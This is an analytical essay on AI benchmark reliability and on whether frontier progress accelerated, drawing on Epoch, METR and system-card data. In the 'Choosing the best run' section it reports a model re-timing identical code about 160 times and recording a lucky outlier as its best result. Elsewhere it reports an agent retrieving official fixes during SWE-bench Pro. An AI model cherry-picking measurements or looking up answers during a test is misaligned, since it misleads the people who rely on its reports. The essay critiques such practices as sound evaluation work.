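Results on a newer programming benchmark suggest a much smaller effect. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models with three scaffolds each. For two of the models, only one of the six differences between scaffolds was statistically significant, at 1.7 points. The third model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower with one scaffold than with the other two. Across all attempts, the scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variance in whether a task was solved, and the model for 2.7%.

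Those percentages make both effects sound smaller than they are, because most of the variance comes from luck and from how hard each task is. If about half of the attempts succeeded, 0.3% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points between scaffolds, and 2.7% corresponds to about eight points between models. The model mattered more, but a scaffold could still produce a lead as large as those developers advertise.

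The benchmark seems to explain part of the disagreement. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings agreed across scaffolds. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing, although the second estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 0.00 to 0.58).

Small samples also account for some score changes. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the scaffold moved one model's score by 27 points on 15 customer-service tasks. But when the researchers repeated one of their tests with nothing changed, the score moved by 13 points.

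The choice of scaffold can even make a new model look worse than its predecessor. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 73.9% with the Terminus 2 scaffold, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores 65.6%. With Google's own scaffold, both score 65.8%.

### Leaked answers

Contamination, the presence of test answers in the training data, is hard to correct for because a model that has seen an answer might have solved the problem without it.

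Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an attempt to measure the effect of memorization. Mythos Preview scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic used another Claude model to compare each solution with the official one and estimate the probability of memorization, then removed suspicious problems and recalculated the scores. Filtering out 8 to 15% of the problems narrowed the lead by at most 3.5 points on any of three SWE-bench tests, so most of the 24-point gain on SWE-bench Pro remained. This method can't catch a model that remembers the idea behind a solution and writes the code differently, but that would have to happen very often to explain a gap this large.

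Rewriting the questions is a more direct check for memorization. Anthropic found that most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, a test on reading scientific charts, were in its training data. It altered 100 questions so that the correct answers changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. Mythos Preview scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals, which suggests that memorization had contributed little. Many of the images from another visual test, MMMU-Pro, were also in the training data, but few of its questions were easy to rewrite this way. Anthropic left that test out of its results.

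Agents can also find answers during the test. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, found that in 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro, the model had retrieved the official fix instead of deriving it. When Cursor hid the projects' later history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved fixes had accounted for about 55 points of the original score, so the model could apparently solve roughly three-quarters of those problems without looking them up. Counting every retrieved answer as a failure would have badly understated its ability. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, so the restrictions widened the gap between the two models.

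### Choosing the best run

Anthropic gives an example of selection by a model. A user had asked Mythos Preview to make a program run faster. After finishing, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly re-timing identical code to get a lucky measurement. Its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded 7.473 as a new best. That result was about two standard deviations below the median. If timings follow a normal distribution, there is a 97% chance that at least one of 160 repetitions would be that fast.

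People can make the same mistake with benchmark scores. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 attempts by agents at SWE-bench Verified tasks. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, with standard deviations of more than 1.5 points. The table shows how much the best of several runs would exceed the average, assuming normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

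| Number of runs | Expected advantage of the best run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |
| 20 | 2.8 points |
| 160 | 4.0 points |

A developer who tries 20 prompts on a new model and reports the best score tends to gain almost three points by chance, even if every prompt works equally well. Rerunning the chosen prompt and reporting only the new score removes this advantage. If some prompts really are better, a fair comparison also requires trying as many prompts on the old model.

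Some benchmarks are designed to score a model's best attempt. One of Anthropic's internal tests records the largest speed-up a model achieves in a demanding piece of code. With the standard scaffold, the speed-up fell from 252× for Opus 4.5 to 190× for Opus 4.6, then rose to 399× for Mythos Preview. But Opus 4.6 reached 427× with an experimental scaffold, so it could already produce code at least as fast as Mythos Preview's.

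### Rerunning the old model

The remedy for changed conditions is to test the old model again under the new ones. The published gain then splits into two parts:

published gain = (new model, new conditions) − (old model, old conditions)

difference between models = (new model, new conditions) − (old model, new conditions)

effect of conditions = (old model, new conditions) − (old model, old conditions)

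The second and third lines add up to the first. If the new conditions affect both models equally, that effect cancels in the second line.

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on Terminal-Bench with repaired tasks and a four-hour time limit, about four times the original. It also ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 under both the original and the changed conditions.

| Model | Original conditions | Repaired tasks and longer limit |
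|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.3% | 75.3% |
| Mythos Preview | 82.0% | 92.1% |

Mythos Preview's new score is 23.8 points higher than GPT-5.4's original one. Seven of those points come from the new conditions, and the other 16.8 reflect differences between the two systems, including their scaffolds. Under the original conditions, the gap between the systems was 13.7 points. Mythos Preview may have benefited more from the extra time, but a three-point change in the gap could easily be noise on 89 tasks.

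The same logic applies to marking. Anthropic found that the model it had used to mark two visual tests sometimes produced badly formatted marks, which lowered the scores. It switched to a better marker and added new tools. It also re-evaluated all its earlier models, so that the improvement in marking wouldn't be mistaken for an improvement in Mythos Preview. It reran Opus 4.6 as well, after finding a bug that had limited some models to 200,000 tokens of text when they could handle a million.

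Evaluators can also use an old model to compare results from two organisations. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad and got 42.3%, while MathArena, which runs mathematics evaluations, had published 47.0%. The 4.7-point gap between the two setups is far too small to explain Mythos Preview's score of 97.6%.

Some benchmark revisions don't require new runs. Terminal-Bench adopted version numbers that show what evaluators have to do. If the first number changes, they must run the models again because the tasks or resources are different. If the second changes, they can regrade the saved answers, and if only the third changes, the old results are still valid.

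A rerun doesn't correct for contamination, because the new model may have seen answers that the old one had not. It can also favour the new model if the developer has tuned the scaffold for it, so *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing each model with several scaffolds. Rerun scores are also noisy. Alternating between the two models over several days prevents busy servers or a temporary fault from affecting only one of them.

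Sometimes the old model is no longer available. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2023 that OpenAI kept its dated versions for only a few months. Evaluators can prepare for this by keeping a model with published weights on their own computers and including it in every round of tests. Nobody else can alter that model, so if its score rises by five points when the other models' scores rise too, the test has probably become easier.

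## Did AI progress across the industry speed up in 2024?

Models improve too quickly for any one benchmark to stay useful for long, so no single test can show whether the industry has sped up. Researchers have built two measures that cover several years, and on both, the best models began to improve faster during 2024. The faster pace has since lasted too long to be explained by a single lucky score. When the change began is much less certain than whether it happened, and most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming.

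### Two measures of overall progress

On any one benchmark, weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%, so it can only rank the models in between. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

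expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 2, a model one unit more capable should score 88%, and one unit less capable should score 12%. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to place those benchmarks on the same scale. For example, if one model has taken an easy benchmark and a medium one, and another has taken the medium benchmark and a hard one, their scores on the medium benchmark link all three. Ho and colleagues found the values that best matched 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

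The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The method assumes that a single number can describe a model, which is a simplification, since Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse than predicted on a test with images.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task the model is expected to complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long human experts take, not how long the model takes. METR times people on software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks (about eight times each, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*), and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as the logarithm of the human time rises. The horizon is the human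 time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon might solve 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so analysts usually report how long they take to double.

### A bend in April 2024

Epoch AI tested for a change in the growth rate of ECI scores, using data on 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It kept only the 17 models that set a new record, then fitted two straight lines that had to meet at a breakpoint. After trying 5,000 possible dates, it placed the break on April 8, 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. A similar analysis of METR's data found that time horizons had grown 40% faster since October 2024.

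A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch compared the two by BIC, where lower is better. The bent line scored 47.0 and the straight one 50.4. But this version of BIC counts the breakpoint as one ordinary coefficient. Under the modified version that counts it as three, the straight line would score better by about 2.2. Counting it as three may be too harsh here, because two lines that have to meet have less freedom to fit noise than two separate ones. Either way, 17 points don't give overwhelming evidence for a bend.

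The scores give even less evidence about the type of break. Epoch compared the bend only with a single straight line, but it published the scores, so other shapes can be tested. A step fits almost as well as the bend. In that model, scores grow by 8.8 points a year throughout and jump once, by 7.3 points, between OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 and its o1 in December. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the data are only about 1.7 times as likely under the bend as under the step.

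Newer models have since made it easier to choose between the shapes. The table compares five record-setting models that were not in the original analysis with the predictions from each shape, fitted to the original 17 points.

| Model | Released | Actual ECI | Straight line | Single step | Bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 151.5 | 152.3 | 155.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 153.2 | 153.7 | 157.7 |
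| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 154.0 | 154.3 | 158.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 155.5 | 155.5 | 160.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 156.9 | 156.7 | 162.9 |

The bend's predictions are all within 1.5 points of the actual scores, while those of the other two shapes are all too low, by 2.5 to 6.2 points. Epoch re-estimated the index between the two sets of scores, but this changed recent models' scores by only about a point. The results could also fit a step in 2024 followed by a separate speed-up in late 2025, but record scores were already rising by about 12 points a year from o1 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so some of the faster growth probably came earlier.

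### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) made a broader comparison. It used ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. It fitted eight curves to each measure, where *y* is the score and *t* is time:

| Curve | What it assumes about progress |
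|---|---|
| Straight line | A constant rate |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models and another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | A straight line or one with a break, whichever BIC prefers |
| Log-augmented line | Slow acceleration: *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) |
| Quadratic | A rate that rises steadily |
| Power law | A rate that rises with a power of time |
| Exponential | A rate that grows by a constant percentage |
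| Hyperbolic | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*), which becomes infinite at time *t*₀ |

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Analyzing them separately from other models allows for the possibility that they start at a higher level, improve at a different rate, or both.

A flexible curve can match past scores closely and still predict badly, so Epoch tested each curve on scores left out of the fit. For ECI, it fitted all eight curves to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far their predictions were from later scores. It then added the next score and repeated the process, a method called expanding-window cross-validation. Epoch had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors in predicting the next six months of scores.

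On three of the four measures, progress sped up compared with a single straight-line trend from 2023 onward. The reasoning split predicted best across those three, with a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by growth two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. The broad conclusions held across four ways of preparing the data, including one that used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

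To test how secure each ranking was, Epoch repeated the comparison with one score removed at a time or, for daily data, with a block of 10% of the days removed. If another curve beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials, Epoch counted that curve among the best too. Epoch calls this an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test. Cross-validation also doesn't remove the benefit of hindsight in choosing the curves. Epoch chose the reasoning split in 2026, when it was already clear that reasoning models had done well, and nobody could have drawn that second line in June 2024.

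WeirdML V2 was the exception, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this test and can't use outside tools. Recent training has not focused on working under these limits, which might explain the steady progress. But the index covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so it could easily have missed a break in the trend.

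The three measures that did accelerate are not fully independent of one another. ECI and the mathematics index both include FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME. METR uses its own tasks, but it tests many of the same models. All three measures also concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. This makes it easy to reward correct answers in reinforcement learning, which developers were using more heavily at the time. Performance on tasks that are harder to check may have improved more slowly.

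### April, September or October?

In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models. Scores rose by 14 points a year across the 13 reasoning models and by 6 points a year across the 10 non-reasoning models. The first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on September 12, 2024, five months after the breakpoint in the earlier analysis.

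These dates differ partly because of the shape of the lines. In September 2024, Epoch's line for reasoning models was already about 4.7 points above its line for the others. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in about February 2024. An analyst who forces them to meet will therefore tend to date the break too early, even if nothing changed until September. So the April date is not good evidence that progress sped up before reasoning models arrived.

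The non-reasoning models provide better evidence for an early change. The highest score among them rose only from 126.2 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 126.5 (Claude 3 Opus, February 2024). Over the next year it rose 11 points, to 137.6 (GPT-4.5), and about 3.5 of those points came before the end of June 2024. The average of 6 points a year therefore combines a nearly flat year with a fast one. Something other than the switch to reasoning models may have contributed to the speed-up, although GPT-4's score is uncertain enough that the flat year could be partly noise.

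Epoch's 90% interval for the date of the breakpoint runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The interval for the size of the speed-up is also wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times the old rate.

Analysts of METR's time horizons also disagree about when progress sped up. According to Ho and colleagues, METR's original 2025 paper identified a possible drop in the doubling time from seven months to four in 2024. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. On those figures, most of the speed-up came in 2025.

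These doubling-time estimates can change a lot with a single model. The record horizon was about 30 minutes in October 2024. On November 19, 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 162 minutes, which implies a doubling every 5.3 months. Five days later, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes, shortening the implied doubling time to 4.0 months. The interval around Opus 4.5's estimate ran from 1.8 to 20 hours.

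Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons would grow about tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the old doubling time of seven months. METR has added harder tasks since its first estimates, so part of the difference could come from the test. But the gap is large, and results from later models show no sign that the 2024 speed-up was temporary.

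### Detecting a speed-up in simulated data

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method would notice a real acceleration by inventing a world in which they knew the answer:

1. They generated models whose capability rose along a straight line until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and then rose faster. They added random noise.
2. They created 30 benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily.
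3. They gave each model a random quarter of the benchmarks, and discarded scores near 0 or 100%.
4. They used only those scores to estimate each model's capability, as they would with real data.
5. They fitted a line with one bend at an unknown date, focusing on the leading models. If the slope after the bend divided by the slope before it exceeded a threshold, they counted an acceleration as detected.

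When growth doubled for all models and the noise was moderate, the change was detected within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did.

However, the method raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. If an analyst initially thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has recently accelerated, and the method never misses a real acceleration, an alarm raises that probability to only about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag cases for further investigation. Epoch AI's plain-language summary gives the two-to-three-month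 figure but leaves out the false-alarm rate.

On real scores, the same method found a break in April 2024, with growth 1.95 times as fast afterwards. Converted to ECI points, Ho and colleagues' growth rates are about 8.4 points a year before the break and 16.4 after it. The increase falls just short of the method's threshold of two, so it does not count as a detected acceleration. The result adds little to Epoch's separate estimate of 1.85 because both analyses use much the same benchmark data.

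Developers might also have tuned recent models to do well on popular tests, which could look like faster progress. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks on which leading developers had published results with other benchmarks. Models appeared slightly more capable on the first group, by 0.12 units on the paper's scale, or two to three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences that large, so this is at most weak evidence of tuning.

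### What a series of records leaves out

Epoch's break analysis used only models that set a new record, so its series could never fall. Ordinary tests for breaks assume that errors are as likely to be negative as positive, but a series of records is more likely to include scores that are too high by luck. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an ECI of 126.2, while the June version has 121.9. Only the higher score enters the series, and it remained the record for almost a year. If it was a few points too high, progress in 2023 was faster than it appears and the later speed-up was smaller.

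The earliest records make growth before the break look faster than it was, because any series of records starts with whichever model comes first, however weak it is. In Epoch's series, the record rose from 104.0 to 118.6 in the first 14 weeks, nearly as much as in a typical year after the break. From GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, it rose by only about 4 points a year. Leaving out the earliest models would therefore strengthen the case for a speed-up.

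More competition can also raise the record without any model being more capable. Suppose several models have the same true ability and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of three scores will be 1.7 points too high on average, and the highest of ten will be 3.1 points too high. If the number of serious competitors grew from three to ten over two years, the record would rise by an extra 0.7 points a year. That would explain only a tenth of the reported increase of about 7 points a year.

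Record scores depend partly on which models developers release and when. Five of the 13 record-setting reasoning models are "pro" versions, which use more computing power on each question. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.0 points higher than the standard GPT-5.5. But scores rose by an average of 15 points a year between the first model in the series, o1-mini, and the last, Claude Fable 5, and neither is a pro version.

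Finally, the series can't show a slowdown until a model sets a new record. Epoch's September 2026 data include 20 models released after Claude Fable 5, and none beat it. By mid-August the trend predicted a record of 164.5, two points higher than the actual one. Two months without a record is too short a time to show a slowdown, but a fit that ends with Fable 5 leaves those months out. The daily version of the data in Epoch's April study avoids this problem by carrying the current record forward.

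### Would the speed-up disappear on another scale?

Whether growth looks steady depends on the units. A time horizon that goes from 4 minutes to 8, 16 and 32 at equal intervals accelerates when plotted in minutes but follows a straight line when plotted in doublings. An upward bend in METR's logarithmic chart therefore means that growth became faster than exponential.

The problem is more serious for ECI because it has no natural unit. The record was about 130 points at the bend. If each point above 130 represented about half as much real ability as each point below it, ability would have grown at a nearly constant rate throughout. Benchmark scores alone can't rule this out, because the spacing of models on the scale depends on the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues assumed. A version with straight lines limited at 0 and 100% fitted the data equally well.

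METR's scale has a clearer meaning, but its steps may not be equally hard either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

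The uneven difficulty of the time-horizon scale strengthens the case for a speed-up in late 2024. The record horizon rose from about 5 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 30 minutes in October 2024, all within the easy part of the scale. It then grew faster, just as the tasks started to get harder. If the scale were adjusted so that equal steps represented equal gains in ability, the earlier progress would look slower and the speed-up larger.

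Errors in the human times matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take, including on tasks that some of them failed. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, but no variation changed the doubling time by more than 10%. Multiplying every horizon by the same number leaves the doubling time unchanged. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, it would underestimate the longest horizons, and the true growth would be faster than reported. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

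## Have Anthropic's and OpenAI's models been improving faster since late 2025?

Anthropic's models have probably been improving faster since late 2025, at least on tasks with clear right answers, but estimates of the speed-up range from almost nothing to nearly threefold. The main evidence from OpenAI is its pretraining loss, which began to fall much faster in early 2026, though benchmark scores did not show a matching acceleration. The causes of these changes are harder to establish than the changes themselves. Some researchers think AI systems are now speeding up their own development, and one of Anthropic's safety thresholds depends on whether that is true.

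### One model above the old trend

Anthropic tracks its models with the AECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company divided the slope of these scores after a breakpoint by the slope before it. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint.

A range that wide is typical when most of the evidence for a break comes from one model. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend. Suppose the old trend was 15 points a year and every earlier model lay exactly on it. The table shows the slope ratio for a line that leaves the old trend at the breakpoint and passes through Mythos Preview's score.

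| Breakpoint | Later slope divided by earlier slope |
|---|---|
| 12 months before Mythos Preview | 1.4 |
| 6 months before | 1.8 |
| 3 months before | 2.5 |
| 2 months before | 3.3 |

The score is the same in every row, but a later breakpoint leaves less time to gain the extra 5.8 points, so the line has to be steeper. Only one model was clearly off the trend, so no test could have distinguished a slope change from a level shift or an outlier.

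Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored only about 1.0 point above the old trend. If all of Anthropic's models had started to improve faster, Opus 4.7 should have been at least as far above the trend as Mythos Preview, so the jump seemed to be a one-time step. The step also seemed limited to Mythos, a new and larger family of models, because a step in every family would have raised Opus 4.7 by 5.8 points too.

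### Adding the unreleased models

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more data. For this outside investigation, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had this access from August 12 to October 29 and did not try the unreleased models itself. METR could place those models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date when most Anthropic employees gained access to them. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

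Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. It based this judgement on several kinds of evidence, most of them confidential. The public part is an analysis of AECI scores. The table combines Brinsa's figures with those in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

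| Analysis of AECI scores | Slope since October 2025 divided by earlier slope |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| Allowing for error in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 |

The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is wide because the AECI, like the ECI, has no natural unit. If the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than METR assumes in its main analysis, recent models gained fewer points by solving them, and the later slope is lower. METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so better scores for the same models would do little to narrow the range.

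The unreleased models matter most for deciding between a single step and a change in slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos with no change in pace. But the later internal models kept moving further from the old trend, which a single step can't explain. They also raised the estimated ratio, which had been about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card.

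However, a jump and a smaller increase in slope could have happened together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matched the data quite well. A line with a single bend can't represent a jump, so it turns the jump into extra slope. METR's later slope is 29 points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15. Suppose the true slope rose only to 25, but scores also jumped four points halfway through the year after the break. A line forced to start from the old trend at the breakpoint would have a slope of about 29.5, or 1.9 times the old one. The same main estimate could therefore come from a 1.9-times speed-up, or from a speed-up of about 1.6 times plus a jump from a larger model.

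The internal models also add less information than their number suggests. Two of them have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, so dprkay infers that each internal model and its public counterpart are checkpoints of the same pretrained model. If so, luck or a design choice that raised one score probably raised the other, and an analysis that treats them as independent will understate the uncertainty.

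Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's text, and it removed most of what METR considered its most informative evidence. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and mark where they depended on the removed material, much of which it said had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can check the AECI analysis, which gives a wide range, but they have to take METR's word that the rest of the evidence supports a factor of about two.

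### Two companies that sped up at different times

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024 and still in use, accepts that Anthropic sped up but proposes a different history. On this account, the bend in the industry's record ECI scores in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, was really a bend in OpenAI's scores. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast, overtook the others and set most of the records for a while. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024. Theirs came in late 2025, is visible in the ordinary ECI without any internal models, and was also roughly a doubling.

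Epoch AI found that the record had risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. If the whole industry had doubled its pace in 2024 and again in 2025, records would now be rising four times as fast as they did originally, which they are not. On nostalgebraist's reading, each company doubled its pace once, and both doublings may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which Anthropic adopted later.

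This would also help explain why METR's ratio drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. If OpenAI's models were already improving quickly before October 2025, including them makes the earlier slope steeper and the change in slope smaller.

Anthropic released a model with a reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the breakpoint. The explanation therefore holds only if Anthropic scaled up this kind of training well after first using it. That is possible, but the public data don't show when Anthropic's spending on it rose.

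New records should help test nostalgebraist's account. If Anthropic now leads the industry, how fast the record rises will increasingly depend on Anthropic's pace. If AECI and ECI points are similar in size, which they may not be, six months at 29 points a year would put the record about seven points above Epoch AI's line. A record that stayed near the line would suggest either that Anthropic had slowed down or that the AECI exaggerates recent gains.

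### From a break to its cause

A test for a structural break estimates when a trend changed and by how much, but it can't distinguish between causes that began at about the same time. Several things changed at Anthropic in late 2025 and early 2026: its models were helping more with research, it was hiring, it was building a larger family of models, and it may have been scaling up reinforcement learning.

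METR was confident that Anthropic's training compute did not grow fast enough to account for the change. It relied on judgement to assess the other explanations, and thought that factors other than AI assistance probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for this attribution. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause.

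Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the overall speed-up came from AI. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

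A twelvefold gain for researchers and a twofold gain in overall progress may look inconsistent, but Cotra shows how they could fit together. Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency with which developers use it, so their growth rates add:

overall pace = growth in compute + growth in efficiency

If compute and efficiency contributed equally to growth, efficiency would have to grow three times as fast to double the overall pace while compute grows as before. If efficiency already contributed two-thirds of the growth, it would have to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

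Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally:

research output ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With experiment compute unchanged, doubling research output takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the nine to about ten, because researchers who work faster also use up the easier ideas sooner. That is close to the twelvefold gain staff reported.

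The match shows that what the staff said is consistent with AI assistance having doubled the pace. It is weak evidence that AI assistance did so, because the calculation assumes that AI caused the whole acceleration, and both the tenfold and the twelvefold figures are very uncertain.

The shape of the curve might eventually provide better evidence. If AI assistance drives progress, better models should help researchers more, and the pace should keep rising. A one-time expansion of reinforcement learning would more naturally produce one bend followed by a straight line, as seems to have happened across the industry after 2024. But a year of data is too little to distinguish the two. A constant rate of 29 points a year and a rate that climbs steadily from 15 to 43 both produce a gain of 29 points over the year, and they are never more than 3.5 points apart. That is less than the 4.8-point difference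 between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, measured from the old trend.

METR and nostalgebraist disagree more about why the speed-up lasted than about how it started. METR thinks factors other than AI assistance mattered a lot in late 2025, which is compatible with a large role for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's faster pace also seems to have lasted well beyond 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research, so a lasting speed-up doesn't require AI assistance. METR's judgment still deserves some weight, because it saw detailed data on Anthropic's reinforcement learning and credited AI with most of the current acceleration anyway, although readers can't check its reasoning. The public evidence alone doesn't support an 80% share for AI any better than a much smaller one.

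The speed-up would matter even if AI assistance contributed little to it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the possible feedback loop into three stages: better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. If AI supplied little extra labour, the obvious alternative explanation for the faster progress is that each unit of research effort now achieves more than expected. That would make the last stage of the loop stronger, so AI assistance would have a larger effect once it arrived.

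### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's evidence is the loss of its pretrained models on text that it had kept out of training. In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist published these measurements and argued that AI companies should use them as a shared measure of progress. The measure is called log-perplexity, or loss:

log-perplexity = −average of ln(probability the model gave to each correct token)

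A lower loss is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the models gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. They placed the bend in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 per year before that date and by 0.156 per year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about four to ten, so the bend doesn't depend on one choice of curve.

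The factor of seven is so large partly because the earlier slope was so small. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. But the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 had lowered loss by about 0.08 in a year or less, so the pace in 2026 is at most about twice as fast as the pace in 2022–23. The factor of seven compares 2026 with a straight line through 2022 to 2025, which averages that quick fall with the long flat stretch after it.

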